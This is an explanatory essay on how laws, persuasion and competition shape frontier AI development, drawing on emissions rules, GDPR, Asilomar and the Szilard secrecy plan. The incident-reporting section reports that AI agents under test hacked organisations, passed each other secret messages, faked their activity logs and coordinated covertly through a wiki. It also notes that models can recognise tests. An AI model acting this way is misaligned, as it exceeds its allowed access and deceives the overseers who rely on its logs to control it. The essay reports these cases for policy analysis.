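These figures assume the maximum fine, which regulators may rarely impose. If Halden expects a fine of a tenth of the maximum, getting caught costs €260 million and the break-even chance of detection rises from 15 to 46 percent. If a rival is about to launch and the delay would cost €900 million instead of €100 million, breaking the law would be cheaper than complying even if detection were certain.

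Losing access to a market can cost a company more than the fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. If Europe provides a fifth of Halden's turnover, a three-month ban would cost it €1 billion. Adding this to the original €800 million lowers the break-even chance to just under 7 percent. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber big fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

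The chance of detection also varies between duties in the same law. Anyone can check online whether a company has published its safety framework, so even a small fine may be enough to get one published. But only a few employees may know about a dangerous incident on the company's own computers, which makes whistleblowers valuable. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, runs an anonymous inbox for people who work with the companies. California bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue.

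The condition is more useful for comparing two drafts of a law than for predicting what a particular company will do. Companies are made up of people, many of whom obey laws without working out the odds, and a team rushing towards a launch may never ask the lawyers.

### Cleaner cars and missing apps

When Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1970, it set emission limits that no car then in mass production could meet. Cars from the 1975 model year had to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models, and from 1976 they had to emit 90 percent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models. Rules that require more than existing products can do are called technology-forcing standards.

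Manufacturers had strong reasons to obey this law. They faced a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost, and had to submit prototypes to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they could sell a model. Most adopted the catalytic converter, which passes the exhaust over metals such as platinum that turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins those metals, so the EPA also required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974.

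Carmakers said they couldn't meet the deadline, and in 1973 they won a one-year delay with weaker interim limits. Most American cars of the 1975 model year still had converters. The full limits for unburned fuel and carbon monoxide took effect in 1980 and 1981, and Congress loosened the limit for nitrogen oxides. David Gerard and Lester Lave trace this history in *Implementing Technology-Forcing Policies* (2005). The law put a new device in millions of cars within five years of passing, but it took more than a decade to achieve the emission cuts it had demanded, and longer still for nitrogen oxides.

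Congress also had advantages that legislators regulating AI lack. Chemists had been working on converters for years, and inspectors could measure emissions in grams at the tailpipe. If a law demanded a 90 percent cut in the danger from frontier models, inspectors would have nothing to measure. Technology-forcing is more plausible for narrower goals, such as making a developer's computers harder to break out of, because testers can attempt a breakout and report whether they succeeded.

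The compliance condition also leaves out a third choice, not building the product. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, seems to have led many app developers to make that choice. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps on Google Play between 2016 and 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared from the store because of the law, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

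The researchers worried more about the apps that were never made than about those that left the market. Nobody knows in advance which apps will become popular, so if half as many people try to make one, some that would have succeeded never get made. Using a model of the market, Janssen and colleagues estimated that the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

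That figure leaves out the value of the privacy people gained, and it depends on the model's assumptions about how developers decide whether to enter. Some of the apps that left presumably made their money from the data practices the law was meant to stop. Google's clean-ups of its store also make a before-and-after comparison harder to interpret. But a halving of new entries is hard to explain away completely, and the study is good evidence that a law can deprive consumers of products without their knowing it.

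Frontier AI laws exempt small builders from most of this burden. California's main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which can afford a compliance department. Because of the exemption, the law could miss a weakest-builder risk from a small company, but extending those duties to small companies would bring back the GDPR problem.

### What frontier developers now have to do

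| Law | In force | Main duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce large-scale risks, keep models secure, report serious incidents |
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents; send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
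| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed in July 2026 | Report critical safety incidents; undergo an annual independent audit |

SB 53 covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The largest developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. For Halden AI, such a penalty would be trivial next to the cost of a delayed release, but SB 53 mostly requires documents, which cost less than delays.

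The law also sets few requirements for what the documents contain. According to an analysis by California State Assembly staff, it prescribes no particular standards, and developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends this approach because developers can experiment while the state bases later rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This defence is reasonable if the state finds out about the demonstrated risks.

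The AI Act comes closest to meeting the demand for outside testing. The Act itself requires model evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, describes outside testing of very capable models simply as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

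On 29 August 2026 the AI Office used its new powers for the first time. It sent leading developers legally binding questions about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. More than 30 companies received a separate set of questions about training data and copyright. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers aren't enough.

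### Who had to be told about the July hack

Governments had little experience with incident reports when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In July 2025, only China and the EU required them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The attack a year later tested both the EU's rule and California's.

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, had both told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has tried to make reporting less frightening by publishing a template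 and stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

It is less clear that the law caused the companies to report. OpenAI also told the public, apparently voluntarily, and the Commission could not fine it until August. A company that expects a story to become public anyway has good reasons to tell the regulator first.

The reporting record is weaker for incidents that attracted less attention. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the July attack but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. A Commission spokesperson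 confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident known as RubyGems.

The company did report another case, in which agents used a German wiki as a noticeboard between May and July. Four outside researchers traced 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission wouldn't say when OpenAI's report arrived, so it may have come before or after the researchers' discovery. Virkkunen said in November that companies had been sending reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press.

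California's rule failed the test more clearly. An official at the state's emergency office, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains how such a large incident could fall outside the rule. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

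Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might meet the first two conditions and that the third would be the hardest to meet. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigation later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception much stronger than it was when the California official spoke, but it doesn't settle whether the attack showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

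The definition is flawed because a company has to know whether its model was deceptive, and what that implies about the risk of catastrophe, before it knows whether it must report. Officials want reports partly because those questions are hard to answer without them. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring short reports on a much wider range of surprising events and letting an agency adjust the list of events by rule.

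So far, California's response to the attack has relied on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, which judges have applied to many other industries. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he calls risky. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it had already published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

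Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless third parties oversee it. If he won, a judge would impose outside oversight on OpenAI without a vote by a legislature, and the order wouldn't bind anyone else.

The European Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information.

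### What can weaken a law after it passes

Legislators write rules for existing technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out that DeepSeek's models fell below SB 53's computing threshold in 2025, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. Better training methods will let builders make more capable models below the threshold. California will review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the reviewers can only advise the legislature, which would have to pass another bill to change them.

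A better reply is that a law can produce the evidence for its own replacement. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law under which companies choose how to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and the state checks their claims. After the July attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. But the evidence for that proposal came from OpenAI and outside investigators, not from SB 53.

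Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it is cooperating. Bonta can ask a judge for more, whereas METR and Redwood Research, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, could examine only 18 days of activity and had to agree not to assess how well the company had responded.

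Subpoenas don't help when the company itself doesn't know what its agents did. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Virkkunen likewise said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. A law that requires companies to report incidents therefore also needs to require them to monitor their agents, because otherwise a company that detects nothing can comply without reporting anything.

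A law in a large market can affect builders abroad, which partly answers a common objection to relying on law. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Companies also follow European rules everywhere if making a separate European version would cost more, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. The effect is weaker when a company can easily withhold a product from Europe, and the rules have little influence on a builder who puts an open-weight model online and wants no European customers.

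Lawyers also disagree about how far the Act applies to American companies' internal research, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The July attack came from models under test, and the Act exempts some research. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research, but it would risk a fight with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

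A state where the builders are based faces a different difficulty, because it may have a financial reason to be lenient with them. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI despite the state's financial stake.

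A company can also pass a regulator's test while breaking the law. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run their full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the cheating by measuring emissions on ordinary drives, and in 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. The case supports unannounced checks in real conditions, and it shows that a company can badly misjudge its chance of getting caught. Since some AI models can already recognise a test without being programmed to, even an honest developer could give the regulator misleading results.

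Finally, a government can withdraw a rule. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but never finalized it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which he could do without a vote in Congress.

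A statute is much harder to remove than an executive order, because a repeal has to get past the same veto points that nearly stopped the statute. The Clean Air Act's limits on cars were delayed and amended, but they outlasted every president who disliked them. This durability also affects design, because a carmaker that expects a limit to last for decades will pay for a new kind of exhaust system, while a developer that expects a rule to disappear after the next election will probably do only the paperwork. Part of Biden's order did survive in California's SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

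## Persuading the people who build

A builder who agrees with an argument will act on it without inspections or fines. The argument may have changed what the builder believes, for example that a certain experiment could start an epidemic. It may have changed what the builder values, such as how much strangers' safety matters compared with a year's lead over a rival. Or it may have changed what the builder thinks colleagues will accept. Someone who privately sees nothing wrong with the experiment may still drop it if nobody in the field would work with a person who ran it.

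People also often agree with an argument without changing what they do. Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but they report eating it about as often. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) cite that finding in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* as a reason to doubt that teaching ethics changes conduct, and then describe an experiment that tested whether it does.

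### Ethics classes and lunch receipts

The three researchers disagreed about what they would find. Peter Singer, the best-known philosophical advocate of vegetarianism, and Bradford Cokelet expected students who studied the ethics of meat to buy less of it. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

Researchers divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. For one week, one group studied the ethics of eating meat and the other the ethics of giving to charity. Everyone had an article to read, an optional video and a 50-minute discussion. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students and focused on purchases of at least $4.99, which left out most snacks. In the meat group, the share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent, while it stayed at 52 percent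 in the charity group. The effect seemed to last at least several weeks. Only one student had clearly become vegetarian, judging by the receipts, and the rest of the drop came from many students buying slightly less meat.

The study has several weaknesses. The researchers couldn't assign students fully at random, and they had receipts only for students who paid with a campus card. They also gave students $10 restaurant vouchers. Two-thirds of these went unused, and only 10 percent of the students who used one in each group bought a meal without meat. All the assistants who taught the meat classes were vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic, so some students may have imitated a teacher they liked. Students' stated views on the ethics of meat barely predicted what they bought (a correlation of –0.13), which is odd if the classes affected purchases mainly by changing beliefs.

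A second study by the same team, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), addressed some of this. The assistants had a mix of diets, and only half the classes saw a film with footage from factory farms. Among students in the classes, meat fell from 51 to 42 percent of the larger purchases, while it didn't change among other students. The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions or to how many pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, although it may have had some effect on purchases. So the reading and discussion probably had some effect on their own.

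Most attempts to talk people out of eating meat do worse than the Riverside classes. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, combined 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants. The average effect was a very small 0.07 standard deviations, and appeals to animal welfare averaged 0.03. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results reduced the overall effect to 0.01, which could easily be zero. The Riverside classes may have done better because students spent an hour arguing about the case instead of glancing at a leaflet, but two studies on one campus do little to offset the results of 41 others.

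The charity group read Singer's argument that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Afterwards they were slightly less inclined to plan on giving up luxuries than students who had never read it. A student gives up almost nothing by buying a cheese quesadilla instead of a burger, whereas Singer was asking for a different way of life. Builders who choose a safer design give up money, time or performance, and an argument probably has a much better chance with them too if it asks them to give up little.

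Unlike students buying lunch, builders often know each other and can see what the others are doing, which helps an advocate.

### Physicists and the chain reaction

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. For five years he had worried that a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms, could power a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and thought it more cautious to play down the possibility.

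On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing and that he would cable if they agreed to. No cable followed. On 4 February Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy, so the French assumed Szilard had given up.

In mid-March the Columbia physicists found that splitting uranium does release neutrons. German troops were occupying the rest of Czechoslovakia that week. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi again, and Fermi, who still thought secrecy was wrong, agreed to follow the majority. The group asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers, then learned that Joliot's team had just published the same discovery.

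Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split atom releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. Szilard's circle therefore telegraphed Paris with a detailed plan to keep such results secret. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted it would work.

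Joliot's team called the plan "very reasonable" but refused. The French physicists later recalled several reasons:

- Joliot believed in open science.
- They couldn't imagine everyone keeping to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting.
- They wanted money to develop nuclear power, and would struggle to get it if someone else published first.
- They expected the Germans to find out anyway. An American press release had also wrongly credited the Washington group with their discovery, which made it look as if the news was already out.

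Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. In April *Nature* printed the French estimate of the number of neutrons, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon warned their governments about uranium.

Secrecy worked better a year later. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, persuaded a furious Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it is suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption, rejected it, and spent the war short of the rare form of hydrogen they chose instead. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

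In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors proposing that they send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, without government involvement. Breit promised authors that they would eventually get credit for their original dates. Germany was defeating France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. The voluntary system lasted until the American government took over the research and its secrecy.

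Szilard's first plan needed every laboratory to agree, and one refusal ended it. The carbon secret needed the consent of one team, and Breit's scheme needed that of a few editors. An advocate who can't persuade all the builders can look for something they all depend on and persuade the people who run it. Breit also made it easier to agree. Szilard had similarly suggested extra pay for young physicists who couldn't publish.

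### A pause in gene splicing

Around 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was joining DNA from a virus that can cause tumours to other DNA. Robert Pollack, a colleague at another laboratory, worried that the combined DNA could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and infect the people working with it. Berg had not planned to put the DNA into bacteria, but he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he stopped, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

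Other scientists soon put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Some of their colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to respond, and its president turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg and others published an open letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend the experiments that looked most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments that involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

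The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and most of them agreed to resume the work under strict rules. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. The mildest level was ordinary laboratory practice, and the strictest required airlocks and a shower before leaving. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

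By then, scientists had reasons besides persuasion to limit their work. NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Legislators were also proposing controls, though none became law. Berg writes that the scientists at Asilomar didn't want to leave the rules to others. But Pollack persuaded Berg, and Berg persuaded the field to pause, before NIH had written any guidelines.

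The danger also turned out to be much smaller than they feared. Berg says that by 2004 scientists had run hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health. So a good argument persuaded capable people to guard against something that mostly wasn't there. They lost little, because they paused a few kinds of experiment for a few months and then loosened the rules as they learned more. But Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes public outcry and political grandstanding after Berg spoke out, and says he didn't want to answer whether he regretted it.

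People often propose "another Asilomar" for new technologies. Berg doubted this would work where economic self-interest or religious conflict had already divided people, because the scientists at Asilomar in 1975 had settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses that keep bacterial numbers down. A mirror bacterium might escape both and spread through people, animals and plants.

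Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but changed course after studying the risks in detail. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders should not support attempts to do so. The group included immunologists and ecologists as well as people who build cells. Their argument worked mainly by changing what builders believed, because the builders had understood the chemistry but had not worked out how an immune system would respond to mirror bacteria.

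Scientists discussed the warning further in Paris and Manchester in 2025. The harder question was where research towards a mirror bacterium should stop. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists who wrote the warning didn't want to prevent the development of such drugs. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would help make them in quantity but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

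The authors thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. The norm against making these bacteria is now two years old, and so far it has mostly required scientists to give up a distant goal. It will be harder to uphold if a laboratory gets close enough to finish one, or if a company finds a profitable product that needs one of the later steps toward making them.

### Why scientists could agree

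In each case only a few people could do the dangerous thing. Weart says that in early 1939 just two groups in the world, at Columbia and in Paris, were running the crucial neutron experiment. A small number makes a big difference when everyone has to agree. If each laboratory has an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is

> two laboratories: 0.9² = 81 percent
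> five laboratories: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent
> twenty laboratories: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 percent

Builders watch each other, so one prominent agreement or refusal makes others more likely to do the same. Szilard used the British and American agreements on secrecy to press the French to join, but Pegram gave up on secrecy once Joliot had refused.

The scientists also had similar training and met at the same conferences. A biochemist could check Pollack's worry against what he knew about *E. coli*, and Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf could telegraph Joliot's colleague Hans Halban because the two men had known each other for years. A warning from an unfamiliar field takes longer to check and is easier to dismiss as ignorant.

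Scientists mostly had little to gain by going ahead. A biologist who ignored the 1974 moratorium could have gained a few months' lead and lost the respect of everyone who reviewed their papers. There was some reward, though, because the same early experiments also raised commercial hopes, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). But Szilard's plan failed with Joliot's team, which expected to lose both credit and funding by keeping quiet.

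Like these cases, frontier AI has few leading developers, and many of their researchers have studied and worked together. But the rewards for going ahead are enormous, and competition can stop chief executives from acting even on arguments they accept. Advocates have therefore also tried to persuade the staff.

### Employees who object

In 2018, Google employees wrote a letter protesting Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the US military analyse drone footage. Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. This was a quick and large success for a protest that relied mostly on a letter and about a dozen resignations.

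The Google employees' protest didn't stop the military from getting the technology, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies. Google dropped the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025, so the protest affected what the company made for at most about seven years.

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it, and found that success was often partial or reversible. They advise campaigners to treat the change itself as a separate stage, which needs continued pressure after the announcement. At Google, that would have meant making the pledge hard to withdraw. The company could edit a web page, but a contract, a board seat or a law could have outlasted the employees who cared most.

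Employees get their power partly from scarcity. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, attributes earlier successes to high demand for scarce AI talent and to a coherent culture among those workers. A frontier developer can replace one researcher, but it would struggle if thirty members of the same team left for a rival mid-project. Employees also know things that outsiders don't, such as which tests the company skipped and which warnings managers overruled.

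Both sources of power can weaken. Reis reports signs that resistance among AI workers has declined as their employers have taken on more military work. In 2021, Google and Amazon employees protested Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google kept the contract and in 2024 fired dozens of people over sit-ins protesting it. Staff who hold valuable shares in their company also have more to lose by slowing it down or leaving. And if AI systems take over more of the engineering, any one engineer's departure will matter less.

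Employees issued another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. In September an engineer left Anthropic and called for a pause in AI development. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then echoed the call to slow down, according to KSL. The order of events is weak evidence that the staff persuaded their bosses, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave both companies another reason to reconsider. Critics said the executives were courting investors before their companies' stock market listings and preparing for elections that could go against them.

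Three OpenAI researchers said that the company fired them in early October, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI replied that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It isn't clear from KSL's report who was right. But the dispute shows a difficulty with relying on inside knowledge, because employees can lose their jobs for sharing the information that makes outsiders listen to them. California's protection for whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks may help, but it wouldn't cover every worry a researcher might want to discuss in public.

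David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, had tried from inside the company to change what it built. He now recommended legislation, saying that the voluntary safety accord the companies had signed at the White House was "no substitute for hard law".

Resigning also sets back the people who wanted the employee to succeed. The departure makes news for a few days, and then the company has one fewer person who will object in meetings. If the most worried people always leave first, those who stay will find it easier to agree with each other. A resignation therefore does the most good when the employee no longer has influence inside the company, or knows something that a legislator or journalist can use.

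### Warnings that helped to start companies

The most serious objection to persuading builders is that it has already gone wrong in AI. People who warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic helped inspire the companies now building it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for more than two decades, is the usual example. The founders of DeepMind met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, so the remark isn't strong evidence of the size of the effect. But his 2015 emails to Elon Musk, which became public in a lawsuit, show similar reasoning. He wrote that humanity almost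 certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. In 2021 a group left OpenAI, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. Its first large investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who also fund research on AI risk.

According to the critics, a warning about AI contains two claims, that the technology will be extremely powerful and that it may be extremely dangerous. An ambitious listener can take the first as a business opportunity and the second as a reason to build the technology themselves, since people tend to think they are more careful than their competitors. Each new company then gives the others another rival to worry about. The critics think investors who care about safety make this worse, because their reputation helps a company recruit people who would otherwise have stayed away. The researcher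 Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic partly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans, and partly because he thought owning a share would bias him.

Szilard's case fits this pattern too. Fear of a German bomb led him to ask for secrecy, but also to join Albert Einstein in urging the American government to support fission research. The warnings Berg and Adamala heard had a different effect, because each was about an experiment to leave undone. Doing the experiment more responsibly, and before another laboratory did, would not have answered Pollack's objection to putting tumour genes into *E. coli*. But an advocate who tells a founder that AI will transform the world and that a careless rival is close to building it has given the founder most of the argument for starting a company.

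The founders reply that the technology was coming anyway. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that much safety research needs access to the most capable models, and that a company has to build them to study them. A careful company developing such models can also set an example. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, before OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one. Tallinn adds that Anthropic's founders could have raised the money from ordinary investors, and that he spends his returns on safety. He accepts the criticism as fair, but doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused to invest.

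The argument that "it would have happened anyway" is most convincing for a single investor in a popular company. It is weaker for the founders of OpenAI, because few people in 2015 were willing to fund an attempt at human-level AI. It is weaker still for all the founders and investors together, because each one's argument depends on the others going ahead.

A rough calculation shows what each side needs to establish. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10 percent without a particular safety-minded company, and that its research and example cut this by a fifth, to 8 percent. If the competition it adds leaves every developer less time for precautions and raises the risk by a quarter, the chance returns to 10 percent and the company has had no net benefit. If competition raises the risk by less than a quarter, the founders were right to start the company. Nobody has measured either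 effect, and most of the people with the best information about both work for the companies.

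## How competition limits what one builder can choose

A chief executive can believe that a model needs three more months of outside testing and still release it tomorrow because a rival is about to release its own. A simple game shows when this happens and what would change it.

### Two builders, two choices

Builders A and B have each finished a model. Each can ship it now or delay until outside testers have examined it. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B.

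| | B delays | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A ships** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delays, A gets 4 by shipping and 3 by delaying. If B ships, A gets 1 by shipping and 0 by delaying. Shipping is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that A does better by shipping no matter what B does. B has the same payoffs, so both ship and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had delayed.

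Now suppose a law imposes a penalty worth 2 on any builder that ships early. Shipping early then gives A 2 instead of 4 if B delays, and –1 instead of 1 if B ships early too. Delaying is now better for each builder, whatever the other does, so both delay and neither pays the penalty. This works only if builders expect to be penalized for shipping early. If the regulator catches only half of early releases, the penalty averages 1 per early release, and the builders have no reason to prefer delay.

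Now suppose there is no penalty, but A alone is persuaded to subtract 2 for the harm from an untested model. A's calculation is the same as under the law, so A delays. B's payoffs haven't changed, so B ships and gets 4, while A gets 0. One untested model reaches the public instead of two, which may be some improvement. But A has lost customers to the builder that cares less about the harm, and will have less influence over the next model.

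Persuasion does better when both builders gain most by waiting together. Suppose mutual delay is worth 5 to each of them, perhaps because customers trust an industry that tests its products. If A expects B to delay, A now prefers to delay too (5 against 4). If A expects B to ship, A still ships (1 against 0). When p is the chance that B will delay, A should delay if

> 5p > 4p + (1 – p), which means p > 1/2

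A will then delay if B's assurance makes A think B is more likely than not to delay. B has no reason to break its word while it expects A to wait. In the original game the same promise would be worthless, because B would gain by breaking it.

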